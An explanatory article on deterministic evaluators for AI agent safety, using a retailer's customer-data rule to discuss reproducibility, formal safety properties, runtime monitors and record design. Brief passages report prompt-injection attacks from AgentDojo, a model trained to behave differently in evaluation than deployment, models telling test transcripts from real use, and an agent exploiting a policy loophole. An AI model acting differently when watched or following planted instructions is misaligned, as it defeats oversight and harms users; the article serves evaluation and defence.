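# Deterministic evaluators for AI safety: what reproducible verdicts require and what they cost

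## What a deterministic evaluator is and what it is for

A deterministic evaluator is a program that reads a record of what an AI system did and always returns the same verdict for the same record. Developers use these programs, alongside language models and human reviewers, to check whether an AI system can do a task and whether it followed the rules while doing it. The need for such checks has grown with AI agents, in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or send an email. Any of these steps can do harm, and a large deployment produces far more of them than people can read.

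### Record, rules and verdict

An evaluator is any program, model or person that reads a record and returns a verdict. Many authors call this a "grader" and keep "evaluator" for the organisation that runs the test. The record covers one run and contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, the final state of the environment, and any reference data the evaluator needs. The verdict may be "violation" or "no violation", "pass" or "fail", or a score.

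The final state belongs in the record because an agent's own words are poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 engineering guide, gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The agent succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation, and an evaluator that has only the messages can't check that.

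A pure function is code whose output depends only on the inputs passed to it and which changes nothing outside itself. An evaluator in this form is

v = f(record, rules)

where v is the verdict, f is the code, and the rules are the conditions that the code applies, together with their settings, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. If two records are identical and the rules are identical, the two verdicts must be identical. Nothing else may enter: no clock, no network or file access, no random numbers, no call to a model. Purity asks slightly more than determinism does. A program that always returned the same verdict but also emailed a manager about each violation would be deterministic and impure, and anyone who ran it again over last year's records would send last year's emails a second time.

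Some toolkits for building agents already include small deterministic evaluators. Strands Agents' *Deterministic evaluators*, the documentation for one such toolkit, states that the "same input always produces the same score". It lists checks for whether the agent's output equals, contains or begins with a given string, whether the agent called a named tool, and whether a named value in the environment matches the expected one. A safety rule usually needs several such checks and logic to combine them.

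### The customer-data rule

Many companies might write a rule that an agent may send a file containing customer data to an outside address only under an unexpired approval. Suppose a retailer's agent emails an export of customer orders to an analytics supplier at 16:50, under an approval that expires at 17:00 that day.

A programmer's first attempt at a check would probably go through the record, find each email with an attachment, and settle three questions as they came up. Has the approval expired? Compare its expiry with the current time. Is the address outside the company? Query the company directory over the network. Is this customer data? Pass the file to a language model and ask. The result looks like an evaluator of one record under one rule, but its real form is

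v = f(record, rules, clock, network, model)

and the last three inputs can change while the record stays the same. If the check runs at 16:55, it passes the email. If it runs at 17:05, it reports a violation, although the agent has done nothing in between. If the retailer buys the supplier in the summer and the directory begins to list the supplier's domain as internal, every old email to that address becomes harmless in retrospect. If the directory's server is down, the verdict depends on whatever the programmer happened to write for that case. And a model that twice receives an export of order numbers and postcodes may call it customer data once and not the other time.

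The clock is the worst of these, because using it would be wrong even if it never changed the verdict. The rule depends on whether the approval was valid when the file was sent, not on the present time. Writing the check as a pure function forces whoever writes it to notice this, since the time of sending then has to come from the record. The record must also hold the list of addresses that counted as internal on that Tuesday and a fixed label saying whether the file held customer data. Somebody or something still has to decide on that label, but the decision must be in the record before the evaluator starts.

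### Three things "reproducible" can mean

People who call an evaluation reproducible may be making any of three claims, and a deterministic evaluator supports only one of them.

Re-scoring means running the evaluator again on a stored record without rerunning the AI system. An evaluator is reproducible in this sense if re-scoring a record always gives the same verdict. This reproducibility is a property of the evaluator function, f, and a programmer can ensure it.

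Re-running means giving the AI system the same task again and getting the same record. Whether this is possible depends on the system under test, and with current agents it mostly isn't. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs per task. It reports that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes that outputs still vary when the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness in its choice of words) is zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

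Replication means that another team gets the same result with its own setup. This depends on nearly everything, including the prompts, the tools, the software around the model and even the company that serves it. According to the same guide, two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

Re-scoring recorded runs gives the same result every time, but re-running the agent may not. Suppose an agent breaks the customer-data rule in 30 per cent of its runs, and a team records ten runs and finds three violations. The team can re-score those ten records a thousand times and will find three violations every time. If it runs the agent ten more times, and the runs are independent, the chance of finding exactly three again is about 27 per cent. A report of "three violations in ten, fully reproducible" would therefore be misleading about the agent, because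 only the evaluator's scoring of the recorded runs is fully reproducible.

### What official texts ask for

The most formal requirement comes from the EU. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that developers of general-purpose AI models can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories of the code include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

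Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to giving their model evaluations internal validity (results as accurate as the test setting allows), external validity (results that can be used to estimate behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on them. A provider may show reproducibility through peer review or an independent reproduction, by securely releasing enough data, code and documentation to the EU's AI Office, or by using public interfaces, standards and tools.

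This definition is broader than re-scoring because it covers the results of the whole evaluation, including the model's behaviour. It is also looser because it requires consistent results, not identical ones. Neither the glossary nor the appendix on evaluations specifies a type of evaluator. A pure evaluator makes the code and data part of the definition easy to meet, but a provider that uses a model as judge could also meet the definition if its results stayed consistent.

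American guidance is voluntary and less settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". The draft came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The Princeton researchers say the draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice, and they urged NIST to treat it as a precondition of safety evaluation as well as an aid to reproducibility. When they read transcripts from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, they found that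 wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules across all models, and that the final accuracy scores did not show this.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guide on the NIST draft but is more specific about scoring. The guide recommends using identical criteria and graders for every model in a comparison, and considering how complex the outputs are when choosing between non-deterministic and rule-based graders. It also recommends keeping full logs that include the model version, provider, settings and commit hash (the identifier of the exact version of the code), because a log may be unusable later without them. The guide's scope excludes several kinds of test, including tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. A check on the customer-data rule falls into both categories. The Network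 thinks many of its practices carry over to agents, but a builder of safety evaluators would still be applying guidance written for a related kind of testing.

### The case for purity

The main argument for a pure evaluator is that if f and the rules stay fixed and the score changes, the records must have changed. Suppose the retailer installs a new version of its agent and violations rise from 12 to 19 per thousand runs. With a pure evaluator, the team can go straight to the records. The rise may still be due to chance, since agents vary from run to run, but that variation comes from the agent. With the naive check, the team would first have to rule out that a batch of approvals had expired before the check ran. The Network gives much the same reason for holding graders constant, because a comparison should pick up differences in the outputs, and changing the grader adds differences in the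 judging.

Purity also helps when somebody disputes a verdict. If the company that supplied the agent denies that a violation took place, it can run the code on the same record and rules on its own machine and get the same verdict as the retailer. It needs no access to the retailer's directory and no account with a model provider, and it can do this even if the provider has since withdrawn the model. The dispute then narrows to whether the rule is sound and whether the record is true. However, the record in this example contains customer data, so the retailer cannot give it to everyone who asks, and a matching verdict does not prove that the record is genuine.

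A deterministic evaluator can also be used to judge old records again. If the retailer discovers in June that its rule failed to account for approvals a manager had revoked early, it can correct the rule and apply it to every record since January. Any verdict that changes will have changed only because of the new rule. The retailer does not have to run the old agent again, which may no longer be possible, but the records must already show the revocations.

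Strands Agents advertises its code-based checks as fast and free, with no calls to a model, and recommends them for the automatic tests developers run whenever they change their software. For safety work, low cost matters mainly because violations may be rare. A team that can afford to judge only one run in a hundred, chosen at random, has a one per cent chance of seeing any particular violation. If the check costs almost nothing, the team can apply it to every run.

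### A verdict can be repeatable and wrong

Reproducibility makes a verdict traceable but doesn't show that it is correct, so accuracy has to be measured separately. All of the arguments above also apply to an evaluator that returns "no violation" for every record. Such an evaluator is a pure function, and its flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the same evaluator judges the same record again, is zero. Outsiders can confirm its verdicts, it handles old records without trouble, and it costs almost nothing to run, but it misses every violation.

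Real checks fail in less obvious ways. The Strands documentation illustrates its text check with an example that searches for the word "Paris" in the answer to a question about the capital of France. That check would also pass the answer "The capital is not Paris" every time.

Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and so had no exactly repeatable answer. After repairs, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score was 95 per cent. Anthropic does not divide the gain among these causes, so the full 53 points should not be attributed to the grader. The rounding fault produced wrong fails,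 which are successful runs that the evaluator marks as failed, and re-scoring with the same grader would have repeated them every time. A team can repair this kind of fault by re-scoring stored records with a corrected grader, whereas the change to the surrounding program required new runs.

A second case from the same guide should worry safety evaluators more. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in one of its own benchmarks where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grading required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them, so an evaluator with this fault consistently rewards disobedience.

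Consistency is therefore both a strength and a weakness. When a model judge errs at random, some of its errors cancel out over many verdicts, but a fixed rule repeats its mistake on every record of the same shape, and the mistake carries into anything calculated from the verdicts. The Princeton researchers saw this in τ-bench, where some answer keys were wrong, so agents that solved a task and were rightly confident were scored as overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. A fixed rule's mistakes are also easier to find because they recur every time, and once corrected they stay corrected.

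Anthropic's guide compares code with the alternatives as follows.

| Type of evaluator | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based | Text matching, software tests, checks on tool calls and final state | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; little nuance; weak on subjective tasks |
| Model-based | Scoring against a written rubric, comparing pairs of answers, several judges together | Flexible, scalable, sensitive to nuance, copes with open-ended output | Non-deterministic; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
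| Human | Expert review, crowdsourcing, spot checks | Highest quality; matches expert users; provides the standard for calibrating models | Expensive, slow, often needs many experts |

The guide summarises one company's engineering experience and gives no error rates. The word "objective" also needs qualifying, because code applies a rule impartially but a person chose the rule. The guide recommends using deterministic graders where possible, model graders where necessary or where a team wants more flexibility, and people sparingly, as a further check.

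It also advises teams to grade what an agent produced and to be wary of grading the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer did not foresee. Opus 4.5, for instance, failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though in Anthropic's view its solution served the customer better. The advice is sensible for a test of ability, but a safety reviewer might well agree with the check that failed Opus 4.5, since an employer would want to know if an agent looks for gaps in its policy. For the customer-data rule, the evaluator has to judge the agent's steps, because the supplier ends up with the same file whether or not the approval had lapsed when the agent sent it.

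## Deciding which safety judgments can be written as fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition in code that a record either meets or does not. Much of what people mean by "safe" has no such condition behind it, and it is better to find this out before writing the code. A builder can put three questions to each rule:

1. Is the fact that decides the matter in the record?
2. Can someone state the condition without words such as "harmful" or "reasonable"?
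3. Would two experts who applied it separately reach the same verdicts?

Policies often put several conditions in one sentence, so the questions work best on one condition at a time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a method for turning written policies into code. The method starts by splitting the text into numbered requirements, so that a reviewer can trace each coded rule back to its clause.

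### Is the fact in the record?

Existing records of agent runs are often inadequate for applying fixed rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded runs from three public collections of agent tests against five general rules. Each rule requires earlier approval for a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending something outside. One of the collections, AgentDojo, tests agents against attackers who plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On its runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs.

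None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so "a transfer without approval" meant the same as "a transfer", and the rules flagged ordinary payments along with fraudulent ones. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. None of the three collections had real timestamps either, so nobody could use them to check whether an approval had expired.

In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to give approvals that better logging could record. In 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the customer-service test, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. A builder should therefore ask first whether approvals happen in a form that software can capture, and then whether the software captures them.

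A rule can be more selective when the facts it needs are available. One refined rule in the same study, similar to the customer-data rule, flags an email only if the recipient did not appear earlier in the run as a contact, meeting participant or sender. On GPT-4o's office-work runs, this refinement cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 15.2 to 10.9 per cent, but it also lowered the share of successful attacks flagged from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent. The drop in flagged harmless runs amounts to only two runs out of 46. Across 1,376 harmless runs by all the models, the refinement removed 37 flags.

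### Can someone state the condition without judgment words?

Rules for customer service often pass this test. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, give the examples of an agent that cancels a non-refundable reservation and one that changes a passenger count when the policy forbids it. Code can detect either by comparing a field with a value. It can check a rule in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) the same way. The rule requires an in-car assistant that switches on the air conditioning to close any window more than 20 per cent open. The system in *TellOnce* (2026), which learns rules from users' corrections to coding agents, uses code more narrowly. It checks only required fields in a reply, explicit word limits and comparisons with a fixed value in code, and leaves rules that need interpretation to a model.

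Many rules combine conditions that code can check with judgments about meaning. *Sapien* (2026) discusses the instruction "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice." Code can confirm that the agent read that file and sent a single email, to Alice's address. Whether the email is a faithful summary depends on what the two texts mean, so the system asks a language model, which sees only the document and the email. Code can check little when a rule depends almost entirely on meaning. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases were unsafe because of their content, such as misinformation or unsafe advice.

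A builder can often replace a judgment word with a number, so that "a reasonable refund" becomes "a refund of at most £50". The new rule is easy to code but not equivalent to the old one, since some refunds of £60 are reasonable and some of £40 are not. The change should therefore have the approval of whoever owns the policy.

Some teams sort rules by how binding they are. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow the contribution rules of software projects. It used a model to write a code check for each mandatory rule within the test's scope and deliberately left out the 166 rules labelled "should". All 823 mandatory rules became checks, but this 100% success rate covers only rules the paper had already selected as in scope.

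### Would two experts agree?

Even when a rule has no vague words and all the facts are on record, the verdict can still be open, as with speed limits. Greg Conti and Woodrow Hartzog presented a paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* at Stanford in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). In the paper's experiment, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes it, a sensor logged a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

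Both the speed and the limit are numbers, but someone still has to decide how many offences a driver commits by speeding for ten minutes. With one reading a second, the driver could get one ticket or six hundred. In a passage of the paper that Slashdot quotes, the researchers say the programmers had to choose how to treat these continuous samples, and that manual enforcement cannot reach this level of detail.

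The practical test is to have two experts independently apply the rule to the same few dozen records, then compare their verdicts. If they disagree because the rule has a gap, the policy's owner can probably fill it with a sentence. If they agree on every fact but disagree about whether the conduct was acceptable, the rule depends on a judgment, and writing it as code would only hide that judgment.

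Even when people agree on a written rule, the code may not express it correctly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* suggests checking this by having a translator describe in plain words what the code requires, without seeing the original policy. The system then compares this description with the policy clause.

### The customer-data rule, condition by condition

The retailer's rule has five conditions, and they do not all pass.

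| Condition | In the record? | No judgment words? | Would experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a file | Yes, as a tool call | Yes | Yes, once the company lists what counts as sending |
| The address was outside the company | Only with that day's list of internal addresses | Yes | Yes |
| An approval covered this file and this recipient | Only if the system stores approvals | Yes, if the approval names both | Not if the manager wrote "send them the usual" |
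| The approval had not expired | Yes, if both times are there | Yes | Yes, once the company says which time counts |
| The file held customer data | The file may be, but the answer is not | No | Not in borderline cases |

The expiry condition is the most straightforward, but the company still has to define the time of sending. If the agent calls the email tool at 16:59:58 and the mail server accepts the message at 17:00:01, the verdict depends on which time counts. Either would do, provided the company picks one and writes it down.

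The condition "customer data" fails. Names with home addresses clearly qualify, but two privacy officers could easily disagree about a list of order numbers and postcodes. The retailer could instead use a condition about where the file came from, for example that it came from one of twelve named database tables. That condition passes all three questions, but the evaluator would then flag a harmless count of rows from one of those tables and pass a file containing customers' names that the agent had copied from old emails. Alternatively, the retailer can keep the original condition and rely on a label in the record. Designers of ability tests face the same choice, and they can sometimes rewrite a task so that code can match the answer exactly.

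The evaluator also needs a verdict for runs in which the rule never applied. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* counts such runs as "inapplicable" rather than as passes. If the retailer's agent sends customer data outside in only 50 of 1,000 runs and breaks the rule in ten of them, compliance is 80 per cent across those 50 runs, but 99 per cent if the other 950 count as passes.

Rules that were never encoded are harder to notice. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The program extracted candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of an airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of a retailer's. Its compliance rates cover only the encoded clauses, so a report of "no violations found" should also list the clauses that have no check.

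### What one run can settle

The three questions concern how a rule is worded and what a record contains. The logical form of some rules also limits what any evaluator can conclude from a run. Computer scientists worked out the main distinctions between logical forms decades before language models.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an endless sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set P of acceptable runs. Their definitions separate two kinds:

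- **Safety property:** if a run is not in P, some finite opening stretch of it already has no continuation in P.
- **Liveness property:** every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation in P.

Informally, a safety property forbids something bad that, if it happens, happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, so a run can still satisfy it whatever has happened so far. "Safety" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with how serious the harm is. The customer-data rule is a safety property because once the file has left without a valid approval, nothing the agent does afterwards can make the run comply. If the retailer required only that somebody eventually approve each export, the rule would be a liveness property.

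Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Splitting a rule this way can help when it seems awkward to code. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a security team's agent that must ensure an incident ticket is "resolved or escalated" before finishing. The paper presents this as a liveness property, but under the 1985 definitions it combines a safety property, that the agent does not finish while the ticket is open, with a liveness property, that the ticket is eventually resolved or escalated. An agent that runs forever without touching the ticket violates only the liveness property.

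Whether an evaluator can judge liveness depends on when it does so. If the record covers a finished run, it shows whether the ticket was resolved, and a pure function can return a verdict. If the record stops halfway, or covers one session of work that continues the next day, the evaluator can't tell whether an open ticket will be resolved later or never. A deadline solves this by turning the requirement into a safety property. "Resolved within four hours" is violated once four hours pass and the ticket is still open.

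### What a monitor can decide during the run

Many teams would like to use the same rules to stop an agent before it does harm, but a monitor that works during the run has less information. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has access to only one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. It has no access to future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the grounds that a later step might make up for it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. The paper shows from these conditions that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

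His simplest example is the rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The second state doesn't permit sending, so the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send. A builder could write the same two-state machine as a pure function and use it to judge stored records.

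Schneider warns that the formal rule matches the intended one only if "send" covers every way of sending, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. The retailer's agent might email the export, upload it to a shared folder, or paste it into a support ticket that the supplier can read. An evaluator that looks only for email attachments would give repeatable verdicts, but it would apply a narrower rule than the retailer intended.

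A monitor that works by halting programs cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor cannot prevent a violation because time keeps passing after it halts the program. An evaluator that reads the record afterwards can detect the violation from the timestamps alone.

### Rules about sets of runs

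Some requirements can't be checked from the record of a single run, however complete. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. One example is a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs. One slow run does not break this limit, because the others may be quick. Another example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. Finding a breach requires comparing a run with what would have happened without those commands.

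"The agent behaves the same whether or not it appears to be tested" is a hyperproperty too, and it matters because safety tests are informative only if behaviour in the test carries over to real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model that researchers trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code in evaluation but not in deployment. A reviewer could read every record one at a time and find nothing wrong, because code is fine with or without type hints. Ordinary models may also be able to tell evaluation from deployment. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which frontier models distinguished test transcripts from deployment transcripts better than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline.

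A deterministic evaluator can still handle some hyperproperties if it receives several records at once. Clarkson and Schneider define a k-safety hyperproperty as one in which k runs or fewer are always enough to show a violation, and prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. In the simplest case the evaluator becomes

v = f(record A, record B, rules)

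where the two records come from the same task with and without signs of a test. Security engineers already use the idea. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes a technique that runs two copies of a program at different security levels and looks for differences in their public outputs.

The comparison is harder with AI agents because two runs of the same task may differ by chance. Requiring identical behaviour would flag nearly every agent, so in practice the team has to compare rates over many runs, such as how often type hints appear in each setting. The requirement then resembles the limit on mean response time, in that no finite set of records proves a violation, because further runs could still bring the two rates together. The rates calculated from the stored records are exact for those records but only estimate the agent's underlying rates.

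The team could also replace the hyperproperty with a stricter rule about single runs. If type hints were the only concern, the team could require them in every run, tested or not, and check each record separately. Schneider points out that a stricter policy may also forbid acceptable runs.

### GroundEval: fixed rules for the use of evidence

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses fixed rules to check whether an agent based its answer on evidence it was entitled to use, a question that seems to call for judgment. In one example, the agent is asked whether an employee, Morgan, could have known by 5 March that a customer was likely to leave, given the information Morgan had access to. An agent that answers "yes" based on a report dated 12 March has used information Morgan could not yet have had, even if the customer did leave.

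Each test has a machine-readable contract that states what the agent must check, which evidence it may use, whose access rights apply and what the cut-off time is. Software drafts the contract by observing a run of the agent, and a person corrects the draft. The contract does not prescribe a sequence of steps, so an agent can take a route nobody foresaw as long as it stays within the limits. But the draft includes only what came up in the observed run, so the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

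Flynt claims three properties for the method. First, answer scores depend on the event log, the documents and the access policy, not on another model's rating. Second, scores for the agent's path, which he calls trajectory scores, are deterministic for a given trace and configuration. Third, the method detects only faults in the use of evidence, such as breaches of access or time limits, insufficient searching and unsupported claims about causes. It does not assess style, persuasion, creativity or subjective quality. This narrow scope makes the first two claims believable because it excludes the judgments that would fail the question about wording.

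The combined score is

S = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

where v is here the violation rate over the run's tool calls, from 0 to 1, and the weights wₐ and wₜ depend on the type of question. In "Silence" questions, where the agent must search the right places before it says that something did not happen, the answer counts for 0.3 and the trajectory for 0.7. Squaring makes the penalty steep at high rates, and a run with violations in half its calls keeps a quarter of its score. At low rates it is mild. One violation in a hundred calls leaves 98 per cent of the score, which would be far too lenient if that one call sent customer data to a stranger. Flynt also reports the violation rates separately, and for a rule like the retailer's the separate figure is the one to use.

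One Silence question in the paper was whether a certain page existed in a company's internal wiki. The agent said it did not, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Flynt gave the question and the agent's prose answer to two model judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0.000 and the trajectory 0.273. With no access violations, the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

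The comparison shows the value of evidence but does not isolate the effect of determinism. The judges had neither the correct answer nor the trace, so they could assess only whether the prose was plausible, and a human reader with the same two texts might well have been fooled too. To test the effect of determinism, Flynt would have had to give the judges the trace and the contract as well, and then check whether they still erred or contradicted themselves.

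Experts might not agree on another of his cases, about whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. Under the contract, the answer is no because her role has no access to the system that stores meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended a meeting with the people concerned. That meeting was apparently about something else, so the contract's answer may well be right. But the contract treats "could have known" as "could have opened the transcript". By that standard, even someone who sat through the whole discussion could not have known about it if they lacked access to the transcript.

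The published score for this case also looks wrong. The paper reports seven access violations, but the combined score of 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, the weighted trajectory score with no deduction for violations. Any reader can find errors like this because the formula is published.

The test was small, with 96 questions about a simulated company, one model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and a single author, who also built the simulation. On two of the three question types, the model gave better answers without access to the company's documents than with it. For Silence questions, its answer score was 0.487 without documents and 0.359 with them. Flynt does not explain the drop, which could be due to a fault in the agent, the questions or the contracts.

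## Replacing live lookups with a complete record

The naive check of the customer-data rule used a clock, a company directory and a language model. To make the check a pure function, the programmer has to list every outside source it uses, capture what each one returns, store those values with the rest of the record and pass them to the function as arguments.

### Listing and capturing the outside reads

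A quick way to start the list is to run the old check with the network disconnected and see where it fails. Reading the code will reveal the rest, such as the clock and any settings files. The retailer's list looks like this.

| Live lookup | What the recorder stores instead | When it does so |
|---|---|---|
| Current time | When the agent called the email tool, and when the mail server accepted the message | At the call |
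| Company directory | The list of internal domains | At the call |
| Approval system | Every approval for that file or recipient, with its expiry and any revocation | At the call |
| A language model's opinion of the file | A label, with who gave it and when | After the run, before judging |
| Settings file containing the rule | The version of the rule in force | At the start of the run |

The timing of the capture affects the verdict. Suppose the agent sends the file at 16:50 and keeps working until the evening. If the recorder copies the directory only when the run ends, and an administrator has added the supplier's domain in the meantime, the record will wrongly show the email as internal. The software around the agent should capture the data, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

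The retailer's directory of internal domains may change once a month, so the retailer can store each version once and put only its identifier in each run's record. The program that calls the evaluator then fetches the right version and passes it in, so the evaluator itself still reads no files. Keeping only the entries that the current rule uses would take less storage, but the retailer could then not apply a corrected rule to old records if that rule needed other entries.

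### Times, and what "as of" means

An event's time is when it happened, and a snapshot's "as of" time is the moment whose facts it describes. For the customer-data rule, both should be the time of sending.

Late entries complicate this. Suppose a manager revokes an approval by phone at 16:40, but an assistant doesn't enter the revocation in the approval system until 16:55. When the agent sends the file at 16:50, the system still shows a valid approval. The agent broke the rule if it required an approval to be in force, but complied if it required only that the agent rely on the best information it had. The policy's owner has to choose between these readings, and the record can support either if it includes both times. No recorder could have included the phone call in the 16:50 snapshot, so somebody has to add it later as a dated correction and leave the original snapshot unchanged.

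Smaller faults in timekeeping can also change a verdict. In the British summer, 17:00 local time is 16:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so an expiry recorded as "17:00" without a time zone is ambiguous by an hour. The clocks on the approval system and the mail server may differ by a few seconds, so the record should state which machine supplied each time.

The record should also include the version number of the rule in force during the run. The retailer may re-score a March run by a rule it rewrote in June, but the March rule is the fair standard for whether the agent did as its owners required. Without a stored version number, people may not remember which wording applied.

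### The resulting record

With everything in place, the retailer's record might look like this, with long values cut short:

```
{
  "format": 1,
  "run": "2026-03-03-0417",
  "rule_in_force": "customer-data, version 3",
  "events": [{
    "tool": "send_email",
    "called_at": "2026-03-03T16:50:07Z",
    "accepted_at": "2026-03-03T16:50:09Z",
    "recipient": "data@supplier.example",
    "file_hash": "9c1f..."
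  }],
  "internal_domains": {
    "as_of": "2026-03-03T16:50:07Z",
    "values": ["retailer.example"]
  },
  "approvals": {
    "as_of": "2026-03-03T16:50:07Z",
    "values": [{
      "file_hash": "9c1f...",
      "recipient": "data@supplier.example",
      "expires_at": "2026-03-03T17:00:00Z",
      "revoked_at": null
    }]
  },
  "labels": [{
    "file_hash": "9c1f...",
    "customer_data": true,
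    "given_by": "privacy officer",
    "given_at": "2026-03-04T10:15:00Z"
  }]
}
```

The evaluator can now settle every condition from its input. The agent sent a file to a domain not on the internal list, and the file is labeled as containing customer data. An approval names that file and recipient, nobody had revoked it, and it had almost ten minutes left. The verdict is "no violation", whether the check runs at 16:55, at 17:05 or next year.

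The record identifies the file by its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any sequence of bytes into a short, fixed-length value, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs that produce the same one. The hash therefore ties the approval and the label to one exact file without copying customers' details into the record.

The retailer should also hash the whole record so it can show later that nobody has altered it. This requires a canonical format, meaning a single permitted way of writing any given content. Otherwise, two programs could write the same facts with the fields in a different order, or write 50 as 50.0, and produce different hashes. A canonical format might put fields in alphabetical order, remove optional spaces, give all times in UTC and allow one way of writing each number. Because the label arrives a day late, the retailer would take one hash when the run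 ends and another after adding the label.

A matching hash shows that the record hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. Someone who can edit both the record and the hash can defeat this check, so the hash should be kept where anyone able to edit the record can't change it, perhaps with the company that supplied the agent. A matching hash also doesn't show whether another record has been deleted, but a gap will show if each record includes the hash of the one before. Nor can a hash show whether the record was accurate when it was written.

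### WebArena Verified: from live pages to stored evidence

WebArena tests agents that operate websites. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on one such agent, describes WebArena's 812 tasks on six privately hosted sites, including an online shop, a code-hosting service and a discussion forum. The original scoring programs looked for expected text in the agent's answer, compared the final web address with a target, or inspected the state of the website after the run. A model judge assessed some answers.

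In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 tasks and rebuilt the scoring for the software company ServiceNow. Their version uses two stored files as its record: the agent's answer in a fixed JSON form, and a log of the traffic between the browser and the website in HTTP Archive (HAR) format, a common standard for recording each request and response. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains these files with worked examples.

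| | WebArena | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Substring matching or a model judge | Exact matching after conversion by data type |
| Actions on the site | Inspection of live pages | Matching of captured network requests |
| Impossible tasks | A general "N/A" | A specific status code |
| Re-scoring without the website | Not supported | Supported |

In one of ServiceNow's examples, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. It writes the months as "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The evaluator converts them to full lower-case names, converts the counts to a standard number format, and then requires an exact match. Substring matching would accept a wrong count of 112 because it contains the correct count, 12. The result file keeps the raw answer next to the converted one, so a reader can spot a faulty conversion. *Surfer 2* instead put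 each WebArena answer to a vote of five model judges.

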